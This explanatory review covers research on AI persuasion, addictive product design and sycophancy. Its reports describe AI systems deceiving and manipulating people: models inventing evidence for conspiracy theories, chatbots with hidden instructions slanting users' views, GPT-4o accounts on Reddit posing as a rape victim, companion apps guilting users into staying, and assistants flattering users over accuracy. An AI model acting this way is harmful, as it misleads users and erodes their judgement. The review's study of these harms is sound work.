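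Listeners can't be relied on to catch the errors. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

The best-known beneficial use of AI persuasion is talking people out of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. Linch considers this result far better than those of earlier attempts by other methods.

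That study couldn't show whether the AI succeeded because it was right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) therefore had AI argue both sides in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The ordinary version did about as well in both directions. One participant's confidence that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the chat.

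True beliefs did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people the AI argued out of a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. In the fourth, participants also wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking made people much less willing to post in favour of the theory, while promoting a theory made them at most slightly more willing. They may have worried that posting would hurt their reputations if the theory turned out to be false.

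The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The AI then raised belief by 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than before, but could still lower it by 11.0. Part of the reduction came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it listed accurate facts. When it did follow its instructions, its effect was 64% of the ordinary model's.

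The truth-only instruction helps a lot, but a model can still mislead people with true statements. It can pick suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side so that the reader infers a false connection. The one-sided adviser from the test cases could mislead people in the same ways.

Whoever runs the model also has to want it to be truthful. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and lowered belief by 14 points even when instructed to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Companies can evidently build restraint into a capable model, but the makers of those three had not built in enough.

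After the AI had promoted a theory, participants had a second, corrective conversation in which an AI told them they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this cut belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than at the start. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemtrails finished at 10%. But these corrections came immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had just read. People outside an experiment would rarely get such a correction, and an AI that misleads with true facts leaves fewer false claims to rebut.

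### Persuasion that looks like argument

In these experiments, the strongest persuasion looks like ordinary argument. A safety test that searched transcripts for guilt trips, threats and false urgency would miss a conversation that moved someone 13 percentage points by listing facts. Adding a fact-check would catch many of the conspiracy conversations, but not those in which the AI misled people using true statements. Measuring how much people changed their minds would not be enough either, because good teachers change people's minds too.

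It is less clear whether this counts as rational persuasion, since hardly anyone can examine 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several ways a large number of claims might persuade people. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also use a mental shortcut and take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. True and false claims persuaded about equally well, which is consistent with people using this shortcut, but also with people weighing every claim sensibly and having no way to check any of them.

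In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford considers the pessimistic possibility that political camps will compete to find, distort or invent facts, and to corrupt the sources language models get them from. Stafford thinks this already happens to some extent, but doubts that facts will lose all their value.

An AI might not need false or misleading facts to persuade people. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them why. The main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job carried almost no formal authority. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. He gained influence over senators by giving them seats they preferred. Many disliked and distrusted him but dealt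 with him anyway.

An AI system could track the wishes of far more people than Johnson did and find far more deals, without lying to anyone. Binder therefore treats honest appeals to self-interest as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become, and expects even this bound to be well above human level for sufficiently intelligent models. Such persuasion could still be dangerous. Everyone might gain from their own deal but still prefer that the AI did not become so powerful, and one person's refusal would do almost nothing to prevent that.

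Johnson was arguably trading rather than persuading, but anyone worried about an AI gaining power should worry about both. A stronger objection is that competition would force AI systems to offer people better terms and keep less for themselves. Binder accepts this but thinks a small lead could grow, because the AI that found the best deals would use its gains to find more. The persuasion experiments can't settle the matter, because none of them gave an AI time to learn what a whole network of people wanted.

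### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The experiments described so far paid people to sit through a conversation, which campaigns and companies can rarely do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had a normal chatbot, and one of those groups finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against the user's view.

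Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect is too small to distinguish from zero, although a broader three-question measure showed a slight effect.

One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of its users. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw the argument. When the chatbot did bring up basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More chances might not have made it much more persuasive. The third of users whose earlier chats gave it the most chances had over twice as many persuasive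 conversations as the third whose chats gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

The comparison between 21 pp and 1 pp also overstates the open conversation's advantage, because participants gave their opinions right after it, whereas many of the covert arguments were weeks old when participants gave theirs. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for a covert argument within the last day, the covert effect was about three times its overall size, though still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues caution that these people were not a random group. Still, the opinion changes in the 2026 debating experiments faded a great deal within months, so the gap would probably have been smaller if everyone had answered later.

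A smaller experiment in the same study is more worrying. During the four introductory weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. The hidden slant had almost half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and more than half of its effect remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently influence users when they are already discussing the subject.

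Few people discuss elections with chatbots, however. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. These are small shares of a very large number of conversations, and they may grow.

A company whose chatbot raised politics more often would risk annoying its customers. Users found even this restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the normal version, and they were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it after the study, although they trusted it just as much. The study probably overestimated the effect in some ways, because opinions on basic income should be fairly easy to move and the researchers paid people to chat often. But the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company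 could also train its model to persuade, so in that respect the study probably underestimated the effect.

### The 2026 midterms and influence operations

Campaigns tried AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that texted voters in a candidate's voice, held thousands of conversations at once and recorded what each voter wanted. People in the texting industry disagreed about whether this would transform campaigning or just make an annoying tool more elaborate.

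Early results were modest. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign's figures from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, the campaign would get 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If each long conversation worked as well as the open one about basic income, which moved 21 people in a hundred, the campaign would win over 36 to 71 voters, enough to matter only in a very close race.

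AI can still save campaigns a useful, though hardly revolutionary, amount of money. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) quotes an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

Tadepalli also cites the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If the adverts had worked, Tadepalli would have expected the Republicans to beat their polls. This is weaker evidence than the texting figures, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts. An AI-generated advert also can't answer a viewer's objections, so we can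 learn little about chatbots from it.

Foreign influence operations have done badly too. OpenAI's first report on them covered five covert operations that used its models. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report dates from 2024, when models were weaker, and it could only include operations that OpenAI had caught, so those that blended in well were less likely to appear in it.

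In one counterexample, researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Linch reports that the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The AI lied freely about its identity, claiming in one case to be a rape victim and in another to be a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The experiment shows AI persuasion working outside a laboratory, but on a forum whose members had asked to hear opposing arguments.

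### Whether superhuman persuasion is coming

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon therefore expects AI persuasion to remain limited for the foreseeable future. A separate article by Simon, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, treats the steady erosion of trust in institutions as a greater danger than swung elections. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants are volunteers who trust the AI as a source by default.

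Linch agrees with much of this as a description of the present. In October 2026, Linch rated AI's overall ability to persuade somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's, giving more weight to AI's limited influence in the world than to the experiments. But in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders, such as Bill Clinton in politics or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, in the near future. Persuasion here includes building relationships and movements as well as winning arguments.

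Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether persuasion includes getting people's attention. Simon treats attention as something a persuader needs before starting, but successful politicians and founders of movements are unusually good at getting people to listen. If this is a skill like any other, AI will probably get better at it. Attention is also limited, though, so if every campaign had an equally engaging chatbot, they would all compete for the same few hours of a voter's week.

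Reply rates would do more to settle the dispute than further laboratory successes, because both sides already accept that AI does well in the laboratory. If newer models got many more voters to answer and keep talking than the 1.7% in 2026, the attention limit would look much less fixed. A campaign could test this properly by randomly assigning everyone on its contact list to AI texts, human texts or no texts, and comparing the groups' opinions months later. Counting people who never replied would keep the chatbot from seeming effective only because it had talked to the most willing people.

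Another useful experiment would follow people who regularly discuss a subject with an assistant they trust. Opinions in the basic income study did not shift further over the weeks, but the chatbot raised the subject too rarely to test whether the effects of frequent conversations accumulate. If they did, AI companies would have much more influence than the midterm results suggest, because their assistants already have people's attention.

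Linch notes that businesses that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work, and much more slowly than software engineers have. If fundraising firms and sales departments began replacing their best people with chatbots without losing income, it would be much harder to argue that AI persuades only in experiments.

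## Superstimuli and addictive design

The persuasion experiments measured changes in people's opinions. An endless feed can take up hours of someone's week without changing any opinions, so if it harms them, it must do so in some other way. One popular explanation of how this happens comes from the study of animal behaviour.

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. Around 1950, the biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks from chicks than a realistic model of a gull's head. In other experiments, birds chose to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs rather than their own. The rod and the plaster eggs are superstimuli, artificial stimuli that trigger a response more strongly than the natural ones the response evolved for.

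Short videos, junk food and flirtatious chatbots may act as superstimuli for people. But so do chocolate cake, detective novels and symphonies, which also exceed anything in nature and mostly do no harm. When a bird sits on a fake egg, the harm is clear because its own eggs go cold. People have aims besides raising offspring, and a reader can reasonably think an evening with a detective novel was well spent, whatever her curiosity evolved for. Calling a product a superstimulus may help explain why people want it so much, but it doesn't settle whether the product is bad for them.

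### Choosing, enjoying and endorsing

Addictive design means product features that raise use beyond what users would choose on reflection. Suppose a man watches short videos in bed until one in the morning. The app records his choice to keep swiping, but he may have enjoyed only the first twenty minutes. The next day he may wish he had stopped at eleven, or he may think he needed the break. People's choice, enjoyment and later approval usually agree for a good sandwich, so a café that sells more sandwiches is probably serving its customers well. A company that tracks only swipes won't notice when the three differ, as they can with the videos.

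The economics paper *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction more exactly, as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people consume more today than they would have chosen in advance. Habit formation can be harmless by itself, as when somebody practises the piano and comes to like it more. But when people also have a self-control problem, habit formation increases their overuse, because each evening of overuse makes the next one more likely.

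### How products hold attention

Endless scroll removes the places where people used to stop, such as the bottom of a page. *Can't Stop* (2026), a seven-day field study of ways to interrupt scrolling, cites earlier work in which people took an average of three and a half minutes to stop after an interruption. The researchers therefore gave 104 participants visual disturbances and vibrations that built up over that length of time, and an ordinary pop-up reminder for comparison.

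Autoplay starts the next episode unless the viewer stops it. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) found that turning it off reduced daily watching and shortened the average session in an experiment with 76 American Netflix users. The lead author, Brennan Schaffner, said the five-second countdown is "hardly enough time" for viewers to revisit their original intentions (UChicago News, *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*). But the participants, who didn't know the results, disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having. Some people presumably want to watch the next episode and find autoplay convenient.

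Refreshing a feed occasionally brings up something wonderful, but usually doesn't. Psychologists have known for decades that animals rewarded unpredictably keep pressing a lever for longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. Slot machines and fishing both reward people unpredictably, but few people consider fishing a public health problem. Notifications bring people back after they have stopped using an app. Some give them a good reason to return, such as a message from a friend, but an app can also send one because the user has been away for a day.

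Ranking by predicted engagement determines what people see when they come back. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. The prediction counts lingering whether the user finds the tweet interesting or infuriating.

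Generative AI could make a video or story for one viewer, whereas a ranking system can only choose among things that already exist. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) reports that in several studies people rated AI-generated content above human work, and it attributes the content's mass appeal to the way developers train the models. But people can prefer an AI-written story to a human one without wanting to read such stories for hours, so these ratings are poor evidence of overuse.

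In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that AI companions have a combination of features that no other object of attachment fully matches. They are always available, respond to what the user says, seem to understand and rarely judge. They can also seem to need care, so a user who leaves loses a source of comfort and feels she is abandoning someone. In one study De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology, though less than the loss of a pet.

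This comes close to calling AI companions superstimuli, but by the strict definition they would have to draw a stronger response than human company does. Replika users still put family first, and they may be unusually fond of the app because they chose it. Experiments on loneliness have had mixed results. In one, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another, texting daily with a companion helped less than texting daily with a randomly assigned person, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

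### Paying people to use less

In 2020, Allcott and his co-authors ran the most informative experiment on unwanted use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones to record time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit formation, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. If the apps were not habit-forming, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

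To measure self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app that took effect the next day. In most cases participants could not override a limit on the spot. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, whereas someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for them.

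The researchers then used an economic model to combine the two results. Limits directly cut use by 22 minutes a day, but using less today also weakens the habit, which reduces later use. Taking this into account, the model implies that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day in the long run, or 31% of the total. The 22-minute figure was measured in the experiment, while the 48-minute figure also depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The model also assumes that the limits completely eliminated self-control problems. If they only reduced those problems, the true figure would be higher.

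Participants varied widely around this average. A later summary of the experiment, also called *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% didn't want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

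Spending less time on the apps slightly raised the paid group's reported wellbeing, mostly because they could concentrate better, but neither group became detectably happier or less anxious. The participants were volunteers, the surveys guided them through setting limits, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. The results are therefore better evidence that unwanted use exists than of how much there is in 2026.

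### Wishing a platform did not exist

People can also regret a product for reasons unrelated to self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. Users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually conclude that both platforms were making them better off.

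The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the respondent's own. They said they would do this if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there. Now the average user was willing to pay $24 to have everyone off TikTok and $6 to have everyone off Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something. They most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying.

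Some students might simply dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, and users wanted those to exist. A more serious weakness is that only about half of the people who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students who were tired of Instagram were probably more likely to agree.

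A student caught in such a trap doesn't have to be weak-willed. She may think carefully and conclude that an hour a day on TikTok is right for her as long as her classmates are on it. Asking whether she would use it less on reflection would therefore miss her complaint. But asking whether people wish a product didn't exist would also pick out products that aren't addictive, such as luxury watches. In an earlier version of the research, which the Becker Friedman Institute describes in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Rolex or Gucci would have preferred a world without any of them.

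### Feeds that users would have chosen

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter showed users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier and more hostile to the other political side than those in the chronological list. Users liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, but they liked its tweets overall slightly more. The common claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want therefore holds for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole.

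The researchers built a third list for each user from tweets the user had said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. People can reflect on what they want and still choose a feed that favours their own side, so reflection alone may not improve public debate.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied the same gap among Americans aged 18 to 24. Of the 38 people who passed the initial checks, 34 said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with lower-quality news. The 20 who completed the study then built a news feed for an imaginary person, and considered it better and more satisfying than one built for engagement. However, it is easier to choose sensibly for somebody else,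 and the participants did not have to use these feeds long-term.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on the real feeds of 9,386 adults in 2024. Its main result was less polarisation with no loss of engagement. If this holds more widely, companies have a weaker excuse for leaving their feeds unchanged.

### What companions do to wanting and enjoying

De Freitas and colleagues showed in experiments that a companion app's pleas can keep people chatting without their enjoying it. They also found large differences between apps. PolyBuzz and Talkie used emotional tactics in more than half of farewells, and Chai used them in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, never used them in 200 farewells, so companion apps evidently don't have to.

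In the first experiment, people who received a neutral goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds. An app can do this every day, so even short delays can add up. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, the researchers found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving.

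Competition may discourage the cruder tactics. When other participants read a reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm, their stated inclination to abandon the app was 74 out of 100, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. After the teaser it was 43, not detectably different from the neutral reply. A company tracking its customer numbers would therefore have good reason to drop the grabbing but not the teaser.

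Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder in precise steps, and had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But people who had talked to warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and more of them intended to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions had no measurable benefit for their emotional or social health.

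About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. A larger share, 45%, came to both want and like the AI more. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at an ending. Because the researchers fixed the number of sessions, the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have talked to the AI for too long.

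Tinbergen's birds preferred oversized eggs, but people did not always find a warmer AI more attractive. Moderately warm versions were the most engaging and created the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. This is only partly reassuring, because the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most attractive level of warmth.

### Testing the rule of reflective endorsement

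These studies suggest that a product is harmful if its users would choose less of it on reflection. By this standard, the endless feed harms some users but not the many who are content with the time they spend on it, so it is hard to say whether the feed itself is harmful. Allcott and colleagues suggest judging individual features instead. A feature is addictive if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time on the product. A company could test this by asking users every Sunday which features they want for the coming week.

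The rule also seems to give the right answer for the pleading companion, because most people who say goodbye would presumably choose an app that lets them leave. But it gives the wrong reason, because someone who felt guilty for ten seconds over the companion's pleas and then left would have lost almost no time and could still object. The rule fails if a lonely user believes that her companion suffers when she is away, because she may think it over and approve of every hour she spends comforting it. Her reflection would count only if it were well informed and independent of the app, since the app's influence can itself produce her approval.

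A gripping novel poses a different problem, because whether a reader endorses the time she spent on it depends on when she is asked and on whether the question is about one night or the whole book. Suppose she plans to stop at eleven but finishes the book at two. By the economists' definition she had a self-control problem, and at breakfast she may wish she had slept. A month later she recommends the book to her friends. Asking readers about specific features works better here too, because few would want the same novel with the suspense removed.

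The rule can miss the problem with a gym subscription. Members who rarely go would choose more exercise on reflection, so the gym passes, even if it profits from people who pay and stay at home. Asking about the payments instead of the visits would catch this, but somebody has to know which to ask about. The techniques themselves can also be harmless. An exercise app that sends nagging notifications and rewards unbroken streaks uses some of the same techniques as a video app, and many of its users want to be nagged.

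### Paternalism and tools for self-control

People who enjoy TikTok may reasonably ask why their survey answers should count for more than what they watch every evening. A man may tell researchers he wants documentaries because he thinks he ought to want them. If a regulator then redesigned his feed to match his answer, he would lose the comedy he actually likes, and the regulator would be imposing respectable taste while claiming to serve his true preferences.

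Tools that let people bind themselves largely avoid this objection. A user who sets a 30-minute limit on Instagram is acting on her own judgement, and people who are happy with their use can ignore the tool. Demand for such tools may not reveal what people want, however, because other researchers have found that people sometimes sign up for restrictions out of confusion or to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept renewing their limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used the limits most also showed other signs of wanting to cut down.

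Limits on phone use have to be hard enough to bypass that they change behaviour, but not so hard that people delete the tool. Most limits built into phones can be dismissed at once. In the 2020 experiment, some participants had to wait two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit. Allcott and colleagues explain that a short wait may be enough if temptation fades quickly, because users are then deciding whether to use the app a few minutes later rather than immediately. Users who need to reply to someone can still get in after the wait.

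Self-binding works worst for people who don't know they need it. Participants slightly but repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, and teenagers may not have settled views about how much is good for them. Default limits that users can change or remove would reach more of these people. Such limits are a little paternalistic, but much milder than banning a feature for everyone, which some legislators and litigants now want.

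One person's time limit cannot free her from a collective trap, because her friends will still be on the platform. Escaping it requires people to commit together. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14, and the pledge takes effect only once ten families with children in the same school grade have signed.

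## Flattery, dependence and shared errors

AI can distort people's beliefs even when nobody is trying to persuade them. A woman who asks an assistant whether her business plan is sound may come away far too confident, even though neither the company that made the assistant nor anyone else cares what she thinks of it.

In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) divide AI's threats to accurate belief into persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a machine), and feedback loops between people and AI systems. They list flattery as an unintended harm under persuasion, and expect the three mechanisms to strengthen one another. Experiments support the worry about flattery fairly well, but the evidence on offloading is weaker, and much of the argument about feedback loops is still conjecture.

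### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant:

1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score replies as those people would.
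3. They adjust the first model to give high-scoring replies more often, without letting it drift too far from its original behaviour.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this process makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. In an idealised version of the third step, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the developers push for high scores. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the original model agrees in 40% of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. If agreeing replies score one point higher, agreement rises to 64% when β is 1 and to 83% when β is 2. If corrections scored higher, the same training would make the model correct people more often.

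Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write many replies and send only the highest-scoring one, it became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Training on approval therefore produces flattery on a large minority of questions.

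The people comparing replies may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as with a thumbs-up button. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 fits this conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the update changed several things at once. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

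Developers could subtract a penalty from the score whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. But they would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement. That is easy when a user gets a capital city wrong, but much harder when she describes a quarrel with her sister.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

The best-known experiments are about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly troubling actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

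The researchers then tested how such endorsements affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table compares those who received endorsement with those who received criticism.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
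|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Participant's own conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but a single conversation still made a difference. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The effect on people's judgement didn't detectably change when the reply was friendlier or when they believed a human had written it, so labelling replies as AI-generated probably wouldn't help much.

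These experiments compared flattery with criticism, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. After one conversation, people who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. The two studies measured somewhat different things, but their results suggest that criticism accounted for part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

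The same team ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the flattering version became no more certain of their views, and no less humble about what they knew, than people with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social contacts, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with other people as before, so the researchers think they had begun to find human company less satisfying in comparison with a chatbot that always seemed to understand them. The difference is small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow.

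### Whether users prefer it

Users mostly like flattery. In the conflict experiments, people who received endorsement rated the reply higher, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose the flattering one, and they tended to say it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

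However, a company that follows its satisfaction ratings might have little reason to add flattery but a good reason not to remove it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people each used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, either to discuss policy or to improve an email. The ordinary version got the same ratings for respect, trust and satisfaction as two versions instructed to flatter. A version told to put accuracy first scored lower on all three, although it was also told to stay respectful. But when simulated users kept pressing the models to accept wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most flattering one.

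The experiment also produced some reassuring results. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, and their final emails were equally good. But only about 50 people used each version in each task, so the study could have missed modest effects.

### True statements that mislead

A chatbot can flatter people without praising them or saying anything false. Rathje and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. People enjoyed the conversations because they felt validated. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

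Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a simple game to isolate the effect of how evidence is selected. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the underlying rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Suppose someone guesses "increasing by two". Seeing 8-10-12 would not reveal the mistake, because it fits both the guess and the real rule, but seeing 2-8-14 would, because it fits only the real rule.

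An AI system supplied two more sequences before people made their final guess at the rule. Only 5.9% of those using ordinary GPT-5.1 found it, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and fell by 57 points in the second. Among people whose chatbot had instructions to praise them, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary chatbot, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the compliments.

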